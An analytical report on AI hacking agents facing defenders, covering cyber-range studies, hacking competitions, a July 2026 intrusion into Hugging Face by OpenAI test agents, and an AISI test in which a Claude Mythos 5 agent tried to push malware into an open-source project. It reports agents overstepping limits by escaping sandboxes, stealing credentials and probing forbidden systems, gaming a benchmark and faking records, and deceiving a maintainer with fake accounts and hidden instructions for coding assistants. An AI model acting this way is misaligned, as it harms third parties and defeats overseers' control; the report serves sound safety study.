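In attack-defence play, teams using the best version of G-CTR, in which a team's attacking and defending agents shared one graph, beat unguided teams by two to one. They beat teams whose two agents had separate guidance by 3.7 to one. Separate guidance may therefore have been no help, or even a hindrance, and some of the benefit of the best version probably came from sharing information. The researchers also chose this version by experiment, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. The results are a reason to study planning against opponents further, but not yet good evidence that game theory makes agents much better at it.

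### Tests by other groups

No other group exactly repeated the comparison in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, but several ran related tests. In the largest, *ZERO-APT*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) of Zhejiang University of Technology matched four attacking systems against an AI defender at three strengths, with 100 runs for each pairing. They strengthened the defender by giving it first cleaner logs and detection rules, then information about the attacker's habits. The weakest defender could see almost nothing, so its results are close to an unopposed baseline.

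| Attacking system | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, while Aurora, ZERO-APT and PentestGPT are research systems built for hacking. Aurora writes its whole plan in advance and cannot revise it. It did well when the defender saw almost nothing but never succeeded against the strongest defender. Claude Code and ZERO-APT scored the same against the weakest defender but 15 percentage points apart against the strongest. In a test without opposition, that difference would not have appeared, and Aurora would have ranked above PentestGPT.

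The opposition was quite artificial, though. The two sides took turns, which removed any advantage from speed. The defender only raised alarms, and a third AI model acted as judge and cancelled the attacker's progress in any round where the evidence was good enough. The judge also gave ZERO-APT an explanation of how the defender had caught it, but gave Claude Code only a success or failure result. Real intruders do not get such explanations, and the extra feedback may account for part of ZERO-APT's lead over Claude Code.

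Boboila and colleagues tested defences on live networks, scoring them on disruption caused by the defender as well as damage done by the attacker. They compared no defence, a defender that follows fixed rules, and the same rules with a language model added. When an attack left clear signs, the rules alone did nearly as well as the rules with the model. When the attacker used a stolen administrator's password, the rules alone scored 0.146, almost the same as no defence (0.145), while adding the model raised the score to 0.390 and protected all five files the attacker was after. This supports the claim that AI defenders can stop attacks on working networks without shutting everything down. But the researchers ran each attack only one to three times, and the attackers moved through prepared alternatives without adapting to the defender's behaviour.

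Fixed protections can also stop many attacks without an active opponent. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep their access to a system they have already entered, first with the system's built-in security controls off and then with them on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 52 of 128 tasks (40.6%) with the controls off and 17 (13.3%) with them on. Agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and kept retrying.

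That result makes the comparisons in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* harder to interpret. The defenders both secured the network and responded to the attacker, and the study cannot separate the two effects. On MHBench, securing the machines was probably enough, because the defenders had finished before the attacker would normally have taken its first flag. A third condition, in which the defender secures the network and then leaves, would help separate the effects. Any further drop in the attacker's success when the defender stays would measure active opposition, the effect that matters most in these paired tests.

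### Limits on both sides

Some of the rules and circumstances favoured the defenders. Opus 4.6 had instructions to be stealthy but still produced a lot of detectable activity, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results overestimate how well defenders detect intruders. When blocked, the model also began attacking the defender's machine and the systems that hosted the exercise, until the researchers forbade this. In one run, it found the defender's instructions, which included passwords, on a computer that both agents used. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

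Defenders faced limits too, since their instructions on the CYBER RANGES networks prohibited them from cutting off access to the attacker's machine if they found it. A real defender could ask the company hosting an intruder's computer to shut it down, which might be the most dangerous response for an AI system that needs computers to keep running.

The attackers in these studies are also no longer the strongest available. Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's The Last Ones range, and none of the studies used the GPT-6 models that beat Zero Energy. Better attackers might make less noise or find mistakes that Opus 4.6 missed, though better defenders might also stop locking themselves out.

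It is also unclear how well AI defenders stand in for human ones. A human team would probably take longer to secure 30 machines than the few minutes these agents needed on small networks. But it could also ask an employee whether a strange login was theirs, bring in outside investigators, or decide that an outage was acceptable. Hacking competitions with human teams give some evidence on how agents perform against people.

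## AI agents in hacking competitions with human teams

AI agents have entered many hacking competitions alongside people, but in most of them the people could not act against the agent. In puzzle-style contests, teams race to solve fixed challenges and cannot interfere with each other. In attack-defence and network-defence contests, by contrast, people try to break into the agent's machines, see how it responds and change their approach.

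### Puzzle-style contests

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, worked with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions, to organise AI entries at two events in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes both events.

The first event, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges each. The best agent finished 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. To make it easy for agents to enter, the organisers used challenges that entrants could solve on their own computers.

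A week later, at the larger Cyber Apocalypse, the same agent came 859th. It solved 20 of 62 challenges, which put it in about the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one. Palisade's own three agents solved between two and five each. Petrov and Volkov attribute the low scores to their software, which was not designed to interact with external machines, as about two-thirds of the challenges required. Nobody was opposing the agents at either event, so a change of challenges was enough to lower their rank considerably.

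Petrov and Volkov also used the human solving times from Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a 50% task horizon of about one hour. Using only the times of the top 1% of human teams gives 1.3 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Like METR's figures, both estimates are for unopposed work.

Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions in 2025, five of them puzzle-style. In PicoCTF, which is aimed at high-school students, Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams. At AI vs. Humans it came 30th of 161, after the researcher in charge started it 32 minutes late. At an invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. It solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, two of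 the hardest events of the year.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 newly written challenges. They gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 participants, and separately ran 12 agent configurations (four agent programs, each with three Claude models) on the same challenges. The best configuration scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.

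Picking the best of 12 configurations somewhat overstates the agents' performance, and the human participants were not especially experienced, since 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest before. But many of them also had AI help. Tang and colleagues found that players' poor prompting often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did, and the autonomous agents avoided that problem.

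By 2026, agents could win some puzzle-style contests. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, reports that a Veria Labs system that ran several models on each challenge solved all 52 at BSidesSF and came first of 688 teams. Fifteen other teams also got the maximum score, so a tie-break decided the winner. The organisers of UMassCTF created a separate "Old Fashioned" division in response to agents that clear easy and medium challenges without human involvement. In April, Include Security still judged in *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) that AI could not solve most of the challenges at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON, on its own.

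Human teams without AI are also getting harder to find for comparison with agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event used agents. The result in the article's title comes from an earlier event, in November 2025, where the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. However, Shapira reports 958 active teams without AI and 120 with it, and the best team from the larger group has an advantage even if the two groups are equally good. In July 2026, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a South Korean contest. A news report by 유 (2026), *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, says that the strategy of combining several AI models decided who won, so the agent's rivals were using AI as well.

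### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) made the comparison on a network in everyday use instead of on artificial puzzles. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large research university's computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines. One of the agents was the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to up to eight others at once. The professionals had up to ten hours of working time, and the researchers counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours.

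Each vulnerability earned points for its severity and for how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. The better of two ARTEMIS configurations, which used a mix of models, came second with 95.2 points, between professionals who scored 111.4 and 90.0. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. The other configuration used only GPT-5 and beat five of the ten professionals. GPT-5 running in OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, beat two of them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for proper statistical tests, so second place is a rough indication at best.

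The university's IT staff knew about the test in advance, and one of them monitored the network while the agents worked. When the security systems flagged an action that would normally have been blocked, staff approved it by hand to let the testers through.

Agents and professionals both benefited from this, so the ranking may still be a fair comparison of how well they find vulnerabilities, but it is weak evidence of how an intruder would fare. ARTEMIS would have lost no points even if it had set off ten times as many alarms as the professionals. It also made mistakes that might matter more against real defenders. For example, it sometimes reported a successful login when the login had failed, and repeated failed logins are a common warning sign. Lin and colleagues list the lack of realistic defensive conditions among the study's main limitations.

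### Mayhem at DEF CON

The earliest case of a machine playing against human hackers who could attack it is from August 2016. A system called Mayhem had just won a tournament among autonomous hacking machines held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and the organisers of the DEF CON contest invited it to play against that year's human finalists (DARPA, 2016). Like the other machines in the tournament, Mayhem used a combination of automated methods, rather than a language model, to analyse programs and to find and repair their flaws.

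Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, less than 2% behind the human team in 14th place, which had 73,368. The winners had 113,555. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest and published these scores, says Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

The organisers had changed the game so that a machine could play. According to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, every challenge was a program in the format of DARPA's tournament, whereas a normal final would have had many formats. This presumably helped Mayhem, but it faced some of the best hacking teams in the world, so last place by a small margin was a respectable result. The scores do not show how much of the deficit came from human attacks and how much from Mayhem finding fewer vulnerabilities.

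No current AI agent seems to have repeated the experiment. Georgia Tech's account of the August 2026 attack-defence final, won by a team that included its students, mentions no AI entrant. The qualifying round allowed help from AI only if people led the effort, which would exclude an agent playing alone, according to one team's account, CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). DEF CON hosted a contest for autonomous agents in 2026, AI Village's *HalCTF*, but its agents attacked prepared targets, not human teams.

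### Defending networks against human red teams

The best recent evidence comes from the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect vulnerable networks from a human red team. The students must also keep services running and complete business tasks that arrive during the event. All the teams face the same red team, which can change its methods as it learns how each team defends itself.

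Claude played twice in the western region in 2025. In February's eight-hour qualifier it came 10th of 28, but Anthropic says that the red team targeted it less aggressively than it targeted the human teams. In March's regional final, which lasted 16 hours over two days, it came 6th of 9, but unlike the students it did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras.

Anthropic reports that Claude's services withstood attacks in the final that did more harm to the students' services. If so, its low rank came at least partly from something other than the attacks. Some of its problems had nothing to do with the red team. For example, Claude could never log on to one server because the server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation filled the model's working memory, and after each automatic summary Claude lost track of its task.

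Anthropic returned to the western final in March 2026 with a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which came 5th of 9. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) is a long account of the event by a member of the red team. This time, the agents did worse than most of the student teams at keeping services up and lost more points to the red team. They recovered points on business tasks, where qweary believes they submitted more responses than all the other teams combined. The judges found over half of those responses nonsensical, made up or incomplete.

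The agents also printed a letter taunting the red team, in which they claimed to have found the machine controlling the attack and several hidden ways into their own network. One of these was a decoy account that qweary had left for them to find, while the access that mattered was elsewhere. The red team replied that the machine was not theirs and suggested that the agents look more closely at their own services and files. Soon afterwards, another attacker took down the agents' router. When it came back, the agents began restoring their services, then started shutting them down again, apparently because they believed the red team had compromised them. They eventually corrected this, but recovery took a long time.

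Later, the agents scanned and probed the red team's own systems. This broke the rules, and the organisers intervened.

This account comes from one participant, who also built the red team's AI tool, and it is hard to be sure that the message caused the shutdowns. Still, it is a good example of active opposition, because the red team learned from the letter what the agents believed and used that to mislead them. AI defenders had already damaged their own systems in the tests by Balassone and colleagues and by Boboila and colleagues, but without anyone encouraging them to.

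At the national final in April 2026, ten student teams and one team of up to 32 Claude agents defended networks against seven security veterans. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says the agents worked with little help from Anthropic's staff and came 7th of 11. Two of the seven attackers concentrated on the AI team, leaving five for the ten student teams, so the agents may well have faced heavier attacks than the students.

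The attackers used AI as well. The two who faced the agents relied so heavily on Claude Code that they sometimes left it running while they went out for food, and during one lunch break it broke into a machine on its own. They still gave it narrow tasks and tried to catch its mistakes, a sensible precaution given that another red team member's agent had started installing malicious software on that member's computer. The result therefore shows how autonomous agents fared against skilled people assisted by similar agents, which may be closer to what an AI system would face in future than a contest with unaided humans.

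### Comparing the rankings

| Contest | AI entrant | Could people attack it? | Place | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, March 2025 | Claude | No | 297th of 10,460 | 97% |
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | Claude | No | 30th of 161 | 82% |
| DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Claude | No | Solved nothing | – |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | Veria Labs' agents | No | 1st of 688 | 100% |
| DEF CON final, August 2016 | Mayhem | Yes | 15th of 15 | 0% |
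| Western qualifier, February 2025 | Claude | Yes, but lightly | 10th of 28 | 67% |
| Western final, March 2025 | Claude | Yes | 6th of 9 | 38% |
| Western final, March 2026 | Claude agents | Yes | 5th of 9 | 50% |
| National final, April 2026 | Claude agents | Yes | 7th of 11 | 40% |

Agents usually ranked lower when people could act against them. They never finished in the top half of a final where they faced real attacks, but they often beat the great majority of teams in open puzzle-style contests.

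The quality of the human teams probably explains much of this difference. Anyone can enter PicoCTF, and many teams in such contests barely try, while the national defence final admits only the best student teams in the country. Task difficulty also matters. Claude solved nothing at the DEF CON qualifier about two weeks after coming 6th of 9 in the western final, because the puzzles were much harder, even though the other teams could not interfere with it. An agent can therefore rank at the bottom against a strong field or on difficult tasks without anyone opposing it.

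Rank is also a poor measure of how much opposition hurts an agent, because the red team attacks the students too. If the attacks halved every team's score, the ranking would stay the same. A low rank suggests at most that the agent coped worse than the students did, and even that is uncertain because business tasks count towards the score. A better test would have the same agents and students defend the same network with and without a red team. Without such a test, the rankings are only weak evidence that opposition hurts agents more than it hurts people. The shutdowns in the western final are more persuasive, because the agents undid their own work after a message from their opponents.

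Model generation confounds some of these comparisons much more than others. It cannot explain the gap between AI vs. Humans and the western final in 2025, because Claude played in both within two weeks. Mayhem, however, has so little in common with current agents that its last place is almost no evidence about them. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and its results show that the software around a model also matters. GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in one system and two when run in another.

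The comparison between years is the hardest to interpret. Claude rose by only one place in the western final between 2025 and 2026, while agents in puzzle-style contests went from respectable places to outright wins. This is weak evidence that progress on puzzles did not carry over to live defence, because one place among nine teams could easily be luck and the competition had changed. In 2026, Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude usage and also paid for the red team's usage. Claude could have become a much better defender and still come fifth, because its opponents and rivals had improved with the same models. All of these live contests took place before the GPT-6 models came out.

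## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Neither company had agreed to these intrusions, whereas both sides in the hacking competitions knew they were in a contest, and referees could step in. Security staff at both companies acted against the agents at various points, which makes this one of the few known cases of defenders responding to autonomous agents on live systems.

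OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the fullest chronology. The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Why test agents attacked anyone

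OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which the agent is supposed to get the flag by using a particular known weakness in a program. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents got out through a shared internal server from which all of them could fetch software packages.

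The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Those that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents on the package server, and started leaving messages for each other there. Within hours, agents using this improvised message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents continued after obtaining the flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined. About 60 mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 mainly hoped to find answers or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test had no such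 check, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face by submitting the flags they already had.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never completed AISI's Zero Energy range.

### A warning on June 27 and a partial fix

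OpenAI had several early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued.

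Staff had therefore detected the right run and understood roughly what it was doing, but they misjudged how serious it was. The agents did not need stealth to survive this first encounter with defenders.

The agents' heavy use crashed the server on July 4, which exposed them again. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken over. They shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement online early on July 6. They also blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI allowed cyber evaluations to resume on July 7.

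The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen one in May. The clean-up did not change the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when a message board and internet access were available. That training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings. Although new agents had no memory of the old board, they had probably learned to look for something like it.

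After the fix, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on July 6, but agents got through by a different route just after midnight UTC on July 8. The earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had started at about 21:00 on July 7, so the fix may have lasted only about three hours once testing resumed.

OpenAI changed the server and then went back to normal work, so the two sides were not adapting to each other, although it looks that way. The agents that started on July 7 faced a slightly harder but static environment, with no team watching for their next move. Many of them may not have known that anyone had tried to shut their predecessors out.

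### Three days inside Hugging Face's systems

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task set up what became the main message board and posted a request for ideas. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. Some became coordinators, assigning work and telling others when to wait. But some agents ignored requests to pause or undid each other's work.

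On July 10, one agent obtained credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. Early on Saturday, July 11, agents extracted some of the company's own credentials from one of its servers, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on a company server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, and Wijk and colleagues put the total number of participants at about 700.

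In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Over the whole attack, they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's internal messaging and private network. They also tried to change Hugging Face's own source code, but no change reached production.

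At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all of the most important coordinators that had still been running. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they think an external process probably killed the agents, because so many were unlikely to run out of budget at once. Hugging Face had not yet locked the agents out, and the remaining ones kept their access for another day and a half. Some downloaded private source code early on July 13.

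### How Hugging Face got them out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise. Several related signals together revealed the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, staff then closed the way in, removed the intruder from the affected machines and rebuilt them, and afterward revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues add that the company contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to remove the agents from a customer's rented sandbox, which the agents had been using as a base.

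The lockout came on Monday, July 13. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

Staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial AI models, but the requests contained real attack material, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. Using their own hardware also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

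OpenAI had turned its own filters off for the test, so the attacking agents did not have this problem. That imbalance could matter a lot in a faster-moving attack, but here it probably made little difference to how far the agents got, because staff were using the models to reconstruct the attack and assess the damage.

The agents still active on July 13 reacted mildly to losing access. One found that a credential had expired and decided to wait. Another took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded, and also decided to wait. A third posted on the message board that its credential was dead and that this line of work was over. Wijk and colleagues quote these three agents, none of which concluded that defenders had caught it. Agents in *CyberPersistBench* similarly mistook blocked actions for ordinary errors.

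### The second break-in at OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On July 13, they stole a key from the package server and used it to forge administrator credentials. OpenAI did not notice, so the key and the code for using it stayed on the server, where other agents could read them. On July 19, agents based on a different internal model came across both in a separate test run and used them to regain administrator control.

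OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. By mid-afternoon, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and they then took control of the cluster the server ran on. At 17:34, one of them captured the flag for its assigned task. Three minutes later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Agents trying to stay hidden might have used the monitoring tool's credentials to interfere with it, but OpenAI reports no such attempt.

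OpenAI responded much more forcefully this time. In the first hours of July 20, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym altogether, cut the sandboxes off from outside networks and removed the package server from the research environment.

Staff also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident, and from this the two companies began to realise they were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

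By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of using the research model's family and locked away the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On July 29, it found one more version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. OpenAI describes no resistance from the agents, but it clearly needed time to find all the running versions.

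### Conflicting dates

The published durations of the Hugging Face attack range from a weekend to four and a half days, mostly because they measure different things. The company's July 16 disclosure describes the intruder moving through its systems "over a weekend". Its later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the intruder inside the infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates of July 11 to 13. The reconstruction also covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives four and a half days because it counts that whole period, including preparation outside Hugging Face's network.

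OpenAI's two August accounts also differ on when the package server was rebuilt. The technical report shows the new server online on July 6, while the timeline in the company's summary lists the rebuild under July 8, the day the agents regained internet access. The technical report is probably right, because it gives exact times and records the three failed attempts in between. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

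A more important discrepancy concerns who detected what. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack but also said that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report shows that the July 19 alert concerned the break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

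### Whom the agents tried to deceive

The agents put a lot of effort into deception, nearly all of it aimed at software. Wijk and colleagues found that agents showed clear interest in tampering with activity records in at least 20% of the transcripts they studied, and that about 7% contained successfully faked entries. These fakes were small and obvious tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their records. Agents also often planned ways around automated security checks at both companies, usually when a check blocked their next step.

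The agents seldom seemed motivated to avoid detection by people. In one of the strongest exceptions, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code. Another considered keeping a method to itself, in case wide use led someone to fix the flaw it exploited. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But only three to six agents seem to have considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none tried. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

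This evidence warrants caution. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the second break-in, and OpenAI's security response was outside their remit. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

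The investigators used that access to have GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it too readily adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and it failed to make clear that the misleading code change was malicious and deceptive.

The transcripts capture a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity that week, so the investigation is decent evidence that most agents were not trying to hide from people, but much weaker evidence that none were. Wijk and colleagues say they could have missed more serious cases, especially if there were only a few, and defenders would most need to know about any agents that hid well.

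### Did the agents beat the defenders?

The delays are the best evidence that they did:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's June 27 alert to the final halt of ExploitGym runs, starting July 19 | 22 days |
| Rebuilt package server online to agents' return to the internet | 47 hours |
| First commands on a Hugging Face server to the last recorded attacker action | 46 hours |
| OpenAI's July 19 alert to the first attempts to stop runs | 5.5 hours |
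| Hugging Face's lockout to OpenAI's discovery of its agents' role | 7 days |

The agents got around a targeted fix within two days, spent most of a weekend inside Hugging Face, which sells services to AI developers, and did much of their damage on July 19, after the alarm had gone off. Both Hugging Face and OpenAI have capable security staff, and OpenAI owned the machines the agents ran on. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", as does Cotra in Planned Obsolescence.

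But for most of this time, almost no one was opposing the agents. OpenAI's staff saw them on June 27 and let them continue. OpenAI's reports describe no attempt to stop them between their return to the internet on July 8 and the alert on July 19, and Hugging Face's lockout came on the third day of the attack there. The agents' fast progress in those periods is impressive hacking, but it is closer to success on a cyber range without defenders than to success against active opposition.

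The defenders succeeded once they acted firmly. Hugging Face's lockout ended the attack on its systems, and OpenAI stopped the agents on its own network by ending their runs. None of the accounts describes agents copying themselves to outside computers, so OpenAI could always switch them off. The agents operated outside human control for a while, but this was not a full loss of control, because people regained it fairly easily once they decided to.

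The defenders' success is also limited evidence of what a lockout can do against active agents. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out, the main coordinators had been gone for a day and a half, apparently for reasons unrelated to the company. If the lockout had come on Saturday afternoon, it would have hit hundreds of busy agents, some of them with spare credentials and a habit of looking for workarounds. They might have found another way in, as they had at OpenAI, or waited for the service to recover. The agents that did face the lockout were too few, and too little concerned with keeping their access, to show whether it would have worked on Saturday.

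It is also hard to predict how well agents that expected opposition would have done. The agents in this intrusion were so noisy that they crashed a server. Agents expecting opposition could have kept quiet, prepared alternative ways in and attacked the monitoring tool when they had the chance. But keeping quiet would have slowed them down and probably prevented much of the open cooperation that made the attack possible.

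The incident is therefore much better evidence of how slowly organisations can recognise and respond to an unexpected intruder than of how well agents cope with determined human opposition. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. An earlier alert might not have helped by itself, because staff had already received one on June 27. OpenAI now also expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe warning is a false alarm.

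## An agent's attempt to win over an open-source maintainer

The agents that broke into Hugging Face rarely tried to deceive people. Less than two weeks later, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to do so in one of AISI's tests. It was trying to get harmful code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes to the code. When a stranger publicly accused it of spreading malware, it argued back under two false names. AISI said in its technical report that it had never before seen an agent deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to.

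### How AISI set up the test

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted outside the test's scope 19 times, in ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

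AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly to let them download tools, so no agent had to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

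In some tasks, agents on the newer, harder range also mistakenly received the prompt written for the older one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that this error put the intended way into the network off limits in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. An agent that followed the prompt literally would have seen no permitted route to the flag. That helps explain why the agent looked elsewhere, but it isn't the full explanation, because agents in some runs went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

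### The argument over the code

In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, the agent searched the internet for words from the range's fictional setting. Chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install software that one of them published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It then offered that project a working bug fix with harmful code hidden inside. For the plan to work, the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had to approve the fix.

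To get that approval, the agent opened accounts under false names and wrote to both developers as people it had invented. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants the developers might be using.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, noticed the proposed change and posted a warning that it contained malware. The agent denied this. It then replaced the harmful code, said the original was an accidental leftover from private testing, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also used its second account to pose as an ordinary user who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the technical report, shows that it timed this comment to make the endorsement look independent. The agent then used its first account to thank the second for checking the code.

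Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent replied "I don't think your warning is fair" to a maintainer, though the warning in the dispute came from Demir. AISI adds that the agent considered starting again under a new identity.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion, SC Media reports. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and decided he had been right. Gooding places an isolated test before the public warning, so there may have been more than one test. The maintainer then closed the request on security grounds. Demir believed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him, according to the Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026).

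### What stopped the agent

Demir was the first to become suspicious, but he had no power over the project. The remaining resistance came from ordinary code review. The agent needed approval from one particular person, the maintainer, who could defeat the attempt by doing nothing.

AISI's staff intervened separately, after their general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28 through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and this workaround triggered the alert. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines, a much faster response than OpenAI's to its July 19 alert.

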